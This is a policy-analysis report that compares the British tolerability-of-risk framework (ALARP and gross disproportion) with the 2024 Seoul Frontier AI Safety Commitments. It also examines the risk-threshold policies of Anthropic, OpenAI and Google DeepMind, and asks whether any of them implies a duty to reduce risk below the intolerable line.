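# The Seoul "intolerable risk" commitments and the tolerability of risk framework

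## The tolerability of risk framework and what would count as following it

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), promising to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. A day later, 27 countries and the European Union promised in the Seoul Ministerial Statement to work on shared thresholds. British safety regulation also treats risks above a certain level as intolerable, but it has a wide middle region below that level, where whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The question is whether the Seoul texts and later work on thresholds contain or imply such a region, and why it was left largely unspecified.

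The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, uses the tolerability of risk framework to sort risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable ones. The standard account is HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), known to practitioners as R2P2. HSE wrote it to explain its own decisions. It welcomed companies that wanted to copy the approach, but asked them to remember that a regulator applies the framework in a different context from theirs. That caution is relevant to AI, where companies have set most of the risk thresholds themselves.

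### Origins

The legal duty at the centre of the framework is older than HSE. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine's owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only by proving a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows. HSE quotes both judges in the principles it wrote for its inspectors and notes that the courts have given little other guidance.

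Parliament made this the general standard in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act requires employers to protect their workers, and members of the public their work may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists usually write "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE applies the same tests to both.

The weighing in *Edwards* sets no upper limit on risk, so it could in principle excuse a very large risk if the precautions were expensive enough. The upper limit came from nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE did so in 1988, in *The tolerability of risks from nuclear power stations*, and revised it in 1992.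 In 1999 HSE proposed extending the scheme to every industry it regulated, and it published R2P2 two years later.

In R2P2, HSE explained that the framework combines three criteria that regulators had used separately. An equity criterion gives everyone a right to some level of protection, and so sets a maximum risk that nobody may be exposed to. Used alone, it often leads regulators to base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. A utility criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, and sets no upper limit on risk. A technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. In HSE's example, it would require a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines plant. In the combined framework, the equity criterion governs the top region, the utility criterion predominates in the two below, and the technology criterion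 supplements them in all three. A policy that set only an intolerable line would be using the equity criterion alone.

### The three regions and their figures

HSE draws the framework as a triangle, with risk increasing from bottom to top. This risk includes both danger to individuals and what HSE calls societal concerns, meaning the wider repercussions when a hazard harms many people at once, affects vulnerable people or causes dread.

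The top of the triangle is the unacceptable region. HSE rules out an activity there as a matter of principle, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can modify it to reduce the risk or there are "exceptional reasons" for keeping it. For instance, emergency crews saving lives may face risks this high for a short time.

An activity can also fall in this region without anyone calculating a probability. This can happen when a hazard is so hard to control that no measure would inspire confidence. Regulations of 1967, for example, banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very difficult to contain. It can also happen when no available safeguard can allay public concern, which is how HSE explains the ban on employing under-18s in certain work with lead. HSE adds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood".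 Bans of either kind are rare in British workplace law.

Below the line is the tolerable region, the middle region in the opening question. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". Society is willing to live with a tolerable risk to secure some benefit, such as employment or electricity, if it is confident that the risk is worth taking and that somebody is controlling it properly. Many individuals may still object to bearing the risk. Society's willingness also depends on the operator assessing the risk on the best available evidence, keeping the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, and periodically reviewing whether new knowledge or techniques call for further measures. HSE expects the resulting risk to be near the bottom of the region or below it.

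The lowest region, called broadly acceptable, covers risks comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually press for further reductions here, but employers still have a legal duty to reduce even these risks further if they reasonably can.

R2P2 attaches numbers to these boundaries only for risks of death.

| Boundary | Figure in R2P2 | What the figure measures |
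|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable to tolerable, workers | 1 in 1,000 per year | One worker's risk of death, for any substantial category of workers over a large part of a working life |
| Unacceptable to tolerable, public | 1 in 10,000 per year | Risk of death to one member of the public who bears an imposed risk "in the wider interest of society" |
| Tolerable to broadly acceptable, workers and public | 1 in 1,000,000 per year | One person's risk of death |
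| Limit for an accident killing 50 or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 per year | Estimated frequency of such an accident at a single major industrial activity |

The last row uses a different unit from the others. The individual figures give the chance that a particular person dies in a given year, while the accident figure gives the chance that an event happens in a given year, whoever it kills. Suppose a chemical works has 5,000 neighbours and a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 50 of them at random. Each neighbour's yearly risk of dying in such an accident is 1 in 500,000, not far above the broadly acceptable level, but the works is exactly at the limit of tolerability for a large accident. A figure quoted without its unit can therefore be misread by orders of magnitude.

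HSE derived the accident criterion from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Reports on them went before Parliament, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE considers the criterion directly applicable only to major industrial installations and doubts that it applies even to a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying it to AI goes beyond what HSE claimed for it.

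HSE also calls all these figures guidelines, to be read with common sense, and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Agriculture, forestry and related work was among the most dangerous sectors in the country, but its yearly death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. Nearly all of British regulators' work on serious workplace risk deals with risks below the intolerable line.

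### How ALARP works

In the middle region, the presumption is that the employer must adopt every available safeguard. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains to new staff that measures should be adopted unless they involve grossly disproportionate sacrifice, which is a different test from an ordinary balancing of costs and benefits. For example, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. For operators of major chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations) reduced the matter to two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE has since withdrawn that guidance, but the questions are still a fair summary of the employer's burden to justify not doing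 more.

Most employers never do the arithmetic, because following relevant good practice is usually enough. This is HSE's term for a standard of control that it recognises as satisfying the law. HSE decides what counts through discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. It cautions that a practice is not good practice just because the whole industry follows it, and that employers do not have to adopt a stricter one just because a few firms have.

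A new technology may have little or no established good practice. HSE then expects the employer to follow whatever practice exists, ask what more would reduce the risk, and compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, working from first principles. Professional judgement is sometimes enough for this comparison. Where the stakes are high and the answer is unclear, a cost-benefit analysis may help. It divides the cost of the safeguard by the money value of the harm it prevents, which gives the proportion factor, also called the disproportion factor.

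Suppose, for example, that 1,000 workers each run a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and a safeguard would halve that risk over their plant's remaining 20 years. Without the safeguard, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 20 × 1/10,000, or two. With it, the expected number is one, so the safeguard prevents one statistical death. If preventing that death is valued at £2 million, ignoring discounting, a standard cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard at any price above £2 million. Under a disproportion factor of 10, the employer must buy it at any price up to £20 million. The employer would therefore have to pay £15 million, which is seven and a half times the benefit, but could decline to pay £25 million, which is twelve and a half times the benefit.

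The £2 million is a round number chosen for this purpose. HSE used about £1 million in 2001 and £1.65 million in 2008. These figures reflect what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of anyone's life. A value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death.

After installing the safeguard, the employer has to consider the next measure, because each worker's yearly risk, now 1 in 20,000, is still well inside the tolerable region. A measure that halved the risk again would prevent half a statistical death over the same 20 years, a benefit worth £1 million. Applying the same factor, the employer could reject it if it cost more than £10 million. For a further halving, the limit would be £5 million. The limit keeps falling until every remaining measure costs too much. ALARP therefore sets no fixed level of risk at which an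 employer may stop. That level depends on which safeguards exist and what they cost, and it changes when someone invents a cheaper one.

The factor of 10 in the example is also an assumption, and it decides the outcome. With a factor of 3, the employer could refuse to pay more than £6 million and would not have to buy the £15 million safeguard. HSE has no single factor or formula for deriving one. It holds that the factor should rise with the risk and that the disproportion "must always be gross", but otherwise leaves the factor to be argued case by case. In its chemical-hazards guidance, HSE mentioned 10 as a suggested upper value and admitted that it was unclear how the factor changes with risk. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, the working convention in nuclear practice has been to use a factor of 10 for an installation at the upper boundary and 1 for one at the lower.

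Other parts of the test are firmer. An employer cannot refuse a measure on the grounds that it can't afford it, because HSE disregards the size of the business and the financial viability of the project. Among several options whose costs pass the test, the employer must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and nearly as safe. HSE also tells its staff that a risk can be ALARP and may still kill someone one day.

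### Disputes over the test and its current status

British lawyers disagree about whether gross disproportion is the right reading of the statute. In the 2011 Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, Lord Mance called it "an unjustified gloss" on wording that requires an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes this passage in its note on the nuclear review. Only some lawyers treat the remark as binding.

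The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the Prime Minister had commissioned to look at how to improve civil and defence nuclear regulation, agreed with Lord Mance in November 2025. It also found that regulators and operators had come to stress "as low as" at the expense of "reasonably practicable", so that they sometimes applied ALARP in a way that required ever lower risks for negligible gains. One reactor designer, for example, added expensive filters that cut emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The Taskforce wanted to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of plain proportionality. It also wanted nuclear regulators to be directed to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. This second proposal would bring the lower boundary close to being a point where risk reduction can stop, which it currently is not.

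Officials have not changed the framework itself. On a page updated in June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the framework on to web pages, with "no intent to change the principles". The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its response to the Taskforce, also ruled out a review of the framework. It promised an expert panel to define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector by June 2026, and legislation to define "grossly disproportionate", with a consultation by the summer and final changes before the end of the year. The timetable has slipped. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations, with some clarifications of risk definitions more than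 90 days late. The 2001 regions and figures are therefore still the ones to compare with the Seoul texts, though the stopping rule may change, at least for nuclear sites.

### Thresholds, red lines and residual risk

AI policy has its own terms for limits, which only partly match the British scheme. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, and every figure in R2P2 is of this type. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as giving a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, and is usually paired with mitigations that the developer must have in place once a model reaches it. A red line is a capability or behaviour that whoever sets it considers unacceptable regardless of mitigations. The British ban on lead work for under-18s is fairly similar. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation, and ALARP applies to this risk.

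Turning a risk threshold into something an engineer can measure requires a model of how harm occurs. For radiation, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took R2P2's broadly acceptable level of one death in a million per year, assumed that each sievert adds 5% to a person's risk of death, and arrived at an objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a nuclear site. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce considers this objective absurdly strict, since the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year anyway. It blames the strict application of the 5% assumption at very low doses, where the evidence is weakest. Basing a capability threshold on a risk threshold similarly requires estimating how likely and how severe the harm from an AI model's capabilities would be, and any error in that estimate carries over into the capability threshold.

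A middle region does not need probabilities, though. Under the rules that R2P2 describes, certain dangerous substances had a maximum exposure limit, which capped how much workers could inhale without specifying their chance of dying. HSE placed these limits at the boundary between the unacceptable and tolerable regions. Employers had to keep exposure under the limit and then reduce it further, as far as was reasonably practicable. Where nobody could estimate the likelihood of an event, HSE assumed that it would happen and concentrated on the consequences. A text built on capability thresholds could work like the exposure limits, setting a measurable threshold and requiring further risk reduction below it.

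### Five features to look for

This report checks the Seoul texts and their successors for five features of the British framework, because whether a text uses the framework's terms does not show whether it follows the framework. A text contains a feature if it states that feature explicitly, and implies one if signatories could not carry out what the text states without it.

1. An upper limit that benefits cannot override. Crossing it has to mean stopping the activity or changing it until the risk falls. A narrow exception for emergencies is compatible with this, since HSE allows one; a limit that gives way to commercial or social advantage is not.
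2. A continuing duty to reduce risk below that limit. A promise to stay under the threshold does not amount to one, because a developer could keep it while leaving cheap and effective safeguards unused.
3. A rule for when to stop. Gross disproportion is the British rule, and a different one would serve if it allowed a developer, or a critic, to work out which further measures the developer may decline. A call for "appropriate" mitigations does not go that far.
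4. A lower level where active effort ends. In Britain this is the level at which the regulator normally stops pressing, and without some equivalent nobody can tell a risk that deserves continuing work from one that does not.
5. A burden on the duty-holder to show compliance. The developer has to demonstrate that it has done enough, to somebody with the standing to disagree. In Britain that is the regulator and finally a court, and an employer who offers no demonstration loses.

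## Thresholds in frontier AI policy before Seoul, 2023 to May 2024

Before the Seoul summit, three leading AI companies had published policies on severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Anthropic (2023) put its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind (2024) announced its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before companies signed the Seoul Commitments.

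Under all three policies, once a model reached a certain capability, the company had to have safeguards in place before training it further or releasing it. The non-profit evaluator METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the companies defined these capability levels by the results of tests on models under development. Later versions have replaced all three documents. METR lists a second version of OpenAI's framework and a third of Google DeepMind's, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April 2026.

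### Anthropic's policy, step by step

Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 models, such as a system that only plays chess, obviously posed no risk of catastrophe and needed no safeguards. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that might give information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but not reliably enough to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3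 model.

A model in training might pass a threshold between tests. Anthropic therefore tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to reach a given capability without any improvement in training methods. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which dangerous capabilities would emerge. If ASL-3 capabilities would emerge at 600 units, for example, the tests would give a warning from 100 units upwards. A model that triggered no warning at 99 units would be tested again at 396, well before it reached 600.

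Anthropic's response to a warning depended on whether the safeguards for ASL-3 were ready. The main one was security good enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. If this security was ready, Anthropic would activate it and continue training. If not, it would pause training and check whether the warning was correct. After a false alarm, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security was ready. If it had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

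Releasing an ASL-3 model required further safeguards. Leading experts on the relevant threats had to attack the model, probably for many dozens of hours per topic, and fail to get significant help with a catastrophe. Anthropic also promised that these models' inputs and outputs would be kept for at least 30 days in case of an emergency, and specified that this promise did not cover Claude 2.

The 30-day rule shows how this differs from ALARP, which presumes in favour of every safeguard whose burden is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An employer in HSE's middle region would have had to apply this test to keeping records for Claude 2 as well. Anthropic did not have to, because Claude 2 was below the threshold. Above the threshold, it did not have to look for further safeguards once the listed ones were working. If a model already on the market proved more dangerous than the tests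 had suggested, and this amounted to an emergency, Anthropic would add the "minimum additional safeguards" needed for responsible service to continue.

The policy had rough counterparts to the top and bottom of HSE's triangle. It ruled out a model with ASL-3 capabilities but without ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic allowed the rules to be loosened only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. ASL-1 required no effort. Because each level added safeguards to the last, the levels also arguably approximated a duty that grows with the risk. At ASL-2, Anthropic promised to follow current best practice on deployment, which is close to HSE's reliance on good practice. But the safeguards at each level came from a list, and Anthropic gave no test for deciding whether a missing safeguard should be added. It also answered for compliance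 mainly to its own board, which could approve changes to the policy.

### OpenAI's scores and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI graded each model from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described the grades as levels of risk but defined them by what a model could do, so they were capability thresholds. In the weapons area, a model was graded "medium" if it gave meaningful help to existing experts, and "high" if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

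Each model received two scores, one before mitigations and one after. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigations, and could continue developing only those at "high" or below, apart from work to make them safer. The second score was meant to measure residual risk, the risk that ALARP governs, but OpenAI used it to check whether a model was within these limits.

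In OpenAI's example, a newly trained model scored "high" for persuasion, meaning that it could sway opinion across a country. Staff would add mitigations until the score fell to "medium", outside auditors would confirm the result, and OpenAI could then release the model. A "medium" model was still about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and OpenAI acknowledged that this made it a significant aid to ordinary scams. A British employer at that point would have had to look for further safeguards. OpenAI's framework did not require this, though the company may have expected to do it sometimes, since a sample scorecard in the same document showed mitigations lowering persuasion from "medium" to "low". The internal group advising on mitigations was supposed to keep them "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety.

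Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was less complete. It defined Critical Capability Levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way, such as by fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. It also set out grades of security and deployment safeguards, but did not yet specify which grade each capability required. If a model came near a critical level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause work or adopt "additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

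One of Google DeepMind's deployment grades came closer to a limit on risk. The developer would set a maximum number of incidents in advance, and could release the model only after testers had shown that the safeguards were strong enough to meet it. Google DeepMind gave no figure for the maximum and set no duty to reduce incidents below it. It said its future mitigation plans would have to balance reducing risk with "fostering access and innovation". This takes account of what reducing risk would sacrifice, but unlike the British framework, it gives no extra weight to safety.

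### ALARP in the UK government's 2023 paper

While the companies were writing these policies, British officials were collecting ideas for what such policies should contain. In September 2023, the Technology Secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Several did on 27 October, as the UK government announced in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, ahead of the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which described nine processes that companies might adopt, some already in use and others still under discussion. Officials called it a potential menu and said they were not mandating any combination of items.

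The first item, "responsible capability scaling", was the trigger logic under a new name. A company would set thresholds in advance, commit to particular mitigations at each, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold without those mitigations in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the government's request, welcomed the idea and presented the company's own policy as an example.

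The government used "risk threshold" to mean either a limit on acceptable risk, such as a level of cyberattack or fraud that no model release should create, or an assessment result that would trigger a particular action. The first meaning is close to a threshold for intolerable risk, while a trigger could be set at any level of risk. Officials also wanted thresholds tied to specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one.

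There was some provision for action between thresholds. Companies could set lower "buffer" thresholds, so that mitigations would be in place before a model approached the most worrying level. After adding the agreed mitigations, they should reassess the residual risk and decide whether more were needed. The reason given was that the agreed mitigations might fail to bring the model back within the threshold. On that reason alone, the reassessment would be another check of whether the model was within the threshold.

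The next paragraph of the paper suggested that companies might adopt criteria for accepting risk, as other industries do. For example, a company might accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The British government had therefore used the central phrase of its own safety law in a paper on frontier AI less than seven months before it co-hosted the Seoul summit.

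The paragraph that gives ALARP as an example does not define reasonable practicability or mention gross disproportion, and it allows criteria of any kind, quantitative or qualitative. The example also comes under the heading of what to do at a threshold, whereas in the British framework ALARP applies everywhere below the intolerable line. A company that adopted ALARP would still have taken on a duty to keep reducing risk. If it also borrowed the case law, it would have had a rule for when to stop.

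The paper also included a partial version of the burden on the duty-holder. Before training a model, a company could give the relevant authorities a safety assessment explaining why the risk was low enough to proceed, but the authorities had no stated power to reject the assessment. The upper limit was also less strict than HSE's, because officials recommended considering a model's potential benefits when assessing its risks and consulting on those benefits when setting thresholds.

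Google DeepMind cited the paper in May 2024 as one of four sources for its framework. The framework summarised responsible capability scaling as identifying dangerous capability levels, detecting when models reach them, preparing mitigations in advance and involving outsiders where appropriate. The summary omitted the criterion for accepting residual risk.

### The European dispute over "as far as possible"

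Two legal scholars, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), had also made a more detailed case for ALARP in AI regulation. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* covers the systems that the European Union's draft Act called high-risk, such as those that affect people's access to jobs, education or public services. It does not discuss the catastrophic risks that concerned the frontier companies.

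The European Commission's 2021 proposal had three tiers that look like HSE's regions. It banned some AI systems as unacceptably risky, imposed detailed duties on high-risk ones and imposed few on the rest. The tiers classified uses of AI, and a separate provision, Article 9(4), set how far developers had to reduce the risk of a high-risk system. They had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and make sure that the residual risk was acceptable.

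Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected that this gives no principled place to stop, since a developer can always add one more safeguard. Their evidence came from medical devices, where European law already used the same words. The international standard for device makers had treated "as far as possible" as equivalent to ALARP until the Commission objected in 2010. The standards body then clarified that economic considerations were not allowed in Europe. The organisations that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document, so the strict rule encouraged companies to hide calculations they were making anyway.

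In practice, device makers showed compliance by pointing to the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI developers to do the same, but doubted that this would be any more principled, because developers would look to what the largest technology companies were doing. They noted that Google had just announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI. HSE addresses the same problem when it warns that a practice is not good practice merely because the whole industry follows it.

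Their preferred remedy was the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and to judge the remaining risk "reasonably" acceptable. They proposed ALARP as a possible compromise between the Parliament's and the Commission's positions. Citing *Edwards* and HSE, they argued that ALARP suits AI because some of AI's dangers are unlikely but very grave, and the test can require precautions whose burden is more disproportionate to their benefit as the risk grows.

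They took seriously the objection that any such test relies on value judgements, and that companies will resolve doubtful ones in favour of lower costs. "As far as possible" at least signals that regulators will not tolerate recklessness. They answered that safety should be given more weight than cost, that uncertainty should be resolved in favour of precaution, and that regulators and affected groups should help decide what is acceptable. Their argument for ALARP therefore depends on a regulator, which the voluntary company policies lacked. Their upper limit also differs from HSE's. They would reject a system whose remaining risk was intolerable relative to its benefits, while HSE's limit applies whatever the benefits.

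The Act the EU adopted in 2024 did not take up their compromise. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024), without the Parliament's "reasonably". Developers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, wording the Act kept from the Parliament. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had thought this wording workable only if courts and regulators read it together with requirements of reasonableness elsewhere in the article. Developers of high-risk systems must therefore keep reducing risk, but the Act does not use gross disproportion to limit that duty. Separate provisions cover general-purpose models, the kind the Seoul companies were building.

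## What the Seoul Commitments require above and below the intolerable line

The Seoul Commitments consist of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces them in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The 16 original signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The UK government added more names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025, and METR has counted four companies that joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

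In the preamble, the companies also commit to "current best practices" on safety. These include red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders, and rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs may "evolve", provided that the companies publish the changes and their reasons.

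| Paragraph | What the companies promise | Connection with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including how well mitigations work | None stated |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor "how close" a model is to breaching them | Creates the thresholds |
| III | Explain how they will choose and apply mitigations | Mitigations keep risks "within defined thresholds" |
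| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold | They proceed only if residual risks stay below it, and otherwise do not develop or deploy the model |
| V | Keep investing in their ability to carry out I to IV, and identify more mitigations "as needed" | Extra mitigations keep risks below the thresholds |
| VI | Assign responsibility and resources inside the company | Through I to V |
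| VII | Publish how they carry out I to VI, with exceptions | Through I to VI |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Through I to VI |

The commitments use "will" for some actions and the weaker "should" for others. Companies "will" set thresholds, but the thresholds "should" reflect input from trusted actors, such as home governments, and "should" come with an explanation and examples. Under paragraph V, companies "will" keep investing, but the sentence on identifying additional mitigations, the only one about looking for more safeguards, uses "should".

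### An upper limit that the company draws

Paragraph IV contains the first of the five features, an upper limit that benefits cannot override. If a model poses risks that "meet or exceed" a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that the risks remaining after mitigation would stay below the threshold. If no mitigations can keep them below it, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model "at all". HSE gives operators in its unacceptable region the same choice between modifying an activity and giving it up, but it allows narrow exceptions, which the Commitments do not. The Commitments also mention no commercial or social benefit that would excuse exceeding a threshold.

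In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls paragraph IV a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy, but also reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework.

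The limit is weaker than HSE's because each company sets its own. Paragraph II concerns risks that "would be deemed intolerable", without specifying who decides. In its summary, the law firm Freshfields describes them as risks "deemed by it", meaning by the company. In Britain, HSE expects those with a stake in the risk to set the boundaries through deliberation and negotiation, and the public can insist on more control than the statistics alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body at the time, consulted the public on licensing companies that run adventure activities. The public supported licensing even though deaths in such activities had been rare and licensing was normally for dangerous work such as storing explosives or running nuclear plants. The rules came into force in April 1996. The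 Commitments give the public no comparable way to lower an AI company's threshold.

A company can also consider benefits when choosing a threshold, as the UK government had suggested in 2023, and it can change the threshold later. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting thresholds in advance stops companies from seeing a risk estimate and then deciding that the risk was acceptable all along. Paragraph IV provides some of this protection because it refers to "pre-defined" thresholds. But the clause on evolving approaches also covers thresholds, so a company with a model nearing its threshold could raise the threshold and publish an explanation. OpenAI's Anna Makanju said in the press release that the company particularly welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science".

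HSE's boundaries also move, and HSE notes that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war. Unlike the companies, however, HSE does not profit from the activities it regulates. Under the Commitments, benefits can influence where a company sets a threshold, but they cannot override it while it is in force.

### Signs of a duty below the limit

The British framework and the Commitments are hardest to compare on the second feature, a continuing duty to reduce risk that is already below the limit. No paragraph of the Commitments states such a duty, but several passages could imply one.

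Companies must monitor "how close" a model is to breaching a threshold, which suggests that risks below the threshold still matter. HSE does something similar when it advises on new housing near chemical plants. It opposes significant developments where a hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death exceeds 10 in a million, raises no safety objection below 1 in a million, and examines cases in between more closely. This is a kind of middle band, but HSE does not have to find the developer at fault for leaving a reducible risk in place. Similarly, a company that monitors its model and finds it at nine-tenths of a threshold knows that it may soon have to act, but paragraph II does not oblige it to act yet.

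In paragraph V, the companies promise to "continually invest" in their ability to assess risks, define thresholds and mitigate effectively. This sounds closer to ALARP, but a company could invest in research under paragraph V, discover a cheap and effective safeguard, and not install it because its model was already below the threshold. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post meant to record which companies already complied with each paragraph, does not assess compliance with this one because it is "too meta to evaluate".

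HSE warns its staff not to equate ALARP with continual improvement. It treats deciding whether a risk is low enough as separate from raising standards. For example, an operator may leave an old plant below modern standards if upgrading it would be grossly disproportionate. Companies carrying out paragraph V would review their safeguards periodically, as British employers must. But they would check whether the risk was still below the threshold, while a British employer would check whether anything more was worth doing.

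Paragraph V also requires companies to "take into account" international standards on risk, which could bring in ALARP indirectly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that IEC 31010:2019, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, describes ALARP as one way of setting criteria for accepting risk. The standard also describes risk-bearing capacity, the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A company could therefore take the standard into account and still choose a criterion designed to protect itself.

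The best practices are stronger evidence. Companies committed to following them for every frontier model, whether or not it is near a threshold. HSE similarly starts by expecting employers to adopt authoritative good practice, or something equally protective, "irrespective of specific risk estimates". The Commitments may be stricter on paper, because "best practices" could mean what only a few firms do, and HSE does not require a standard merely because a few firms have reached it. Because the companies promised "current" practices and the list is open-ended, the duty should grow as practice improves.

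But some of the listed practices have little to do with reducing severe risks, such as helping users to recognise AI-generated audio and video, or building AI that addresses "the world's greatest challenges". Others are loosely worded, such as the promise to "work toward" sharing information. More importantly, a company that has adopted every current best practice does not have to ask what more would reduce the risk, whereas a British employer with a new technology would. The preamble therefore sets a rising minimum standard below the threshold, but it does not require companies to keep reducing risk as far as is reasonable.

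The word "intolerable" might imply the rest of HSE's scheme, in which a risk below the intolerable line is tolerable only if somebody is keeping it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The UK government mentioned ALARP in its 2023 paper, so it is plausible that the word comes from British risk regulation. But "intolerable" is also an ordinary English word for "too much to accept", and nothing in the Commitments refers to HSE, ALARP or workplace law. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* called the limits in the Commitments "acceptable risk thresholds" in its summary and "unacceptable risk thresholds" in the article. Both names fit a single line separating acceptable from unacceptable risks, with no tolerable region in between.

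### Why the duties stop at the line

The strongest evidence against an implied middle region is the purpose of each duty to mitigate. The mitigations in paragraph III are meant to keep risks "within defined thresholds". Paragraph IV lets a company proceed once residual risks would stay below the thresholds, and paragraph V has it identify additional mitigations "as needed" to keep them there. None of this wording gives a company a reason to lower a risk that is already safely below its threshold.

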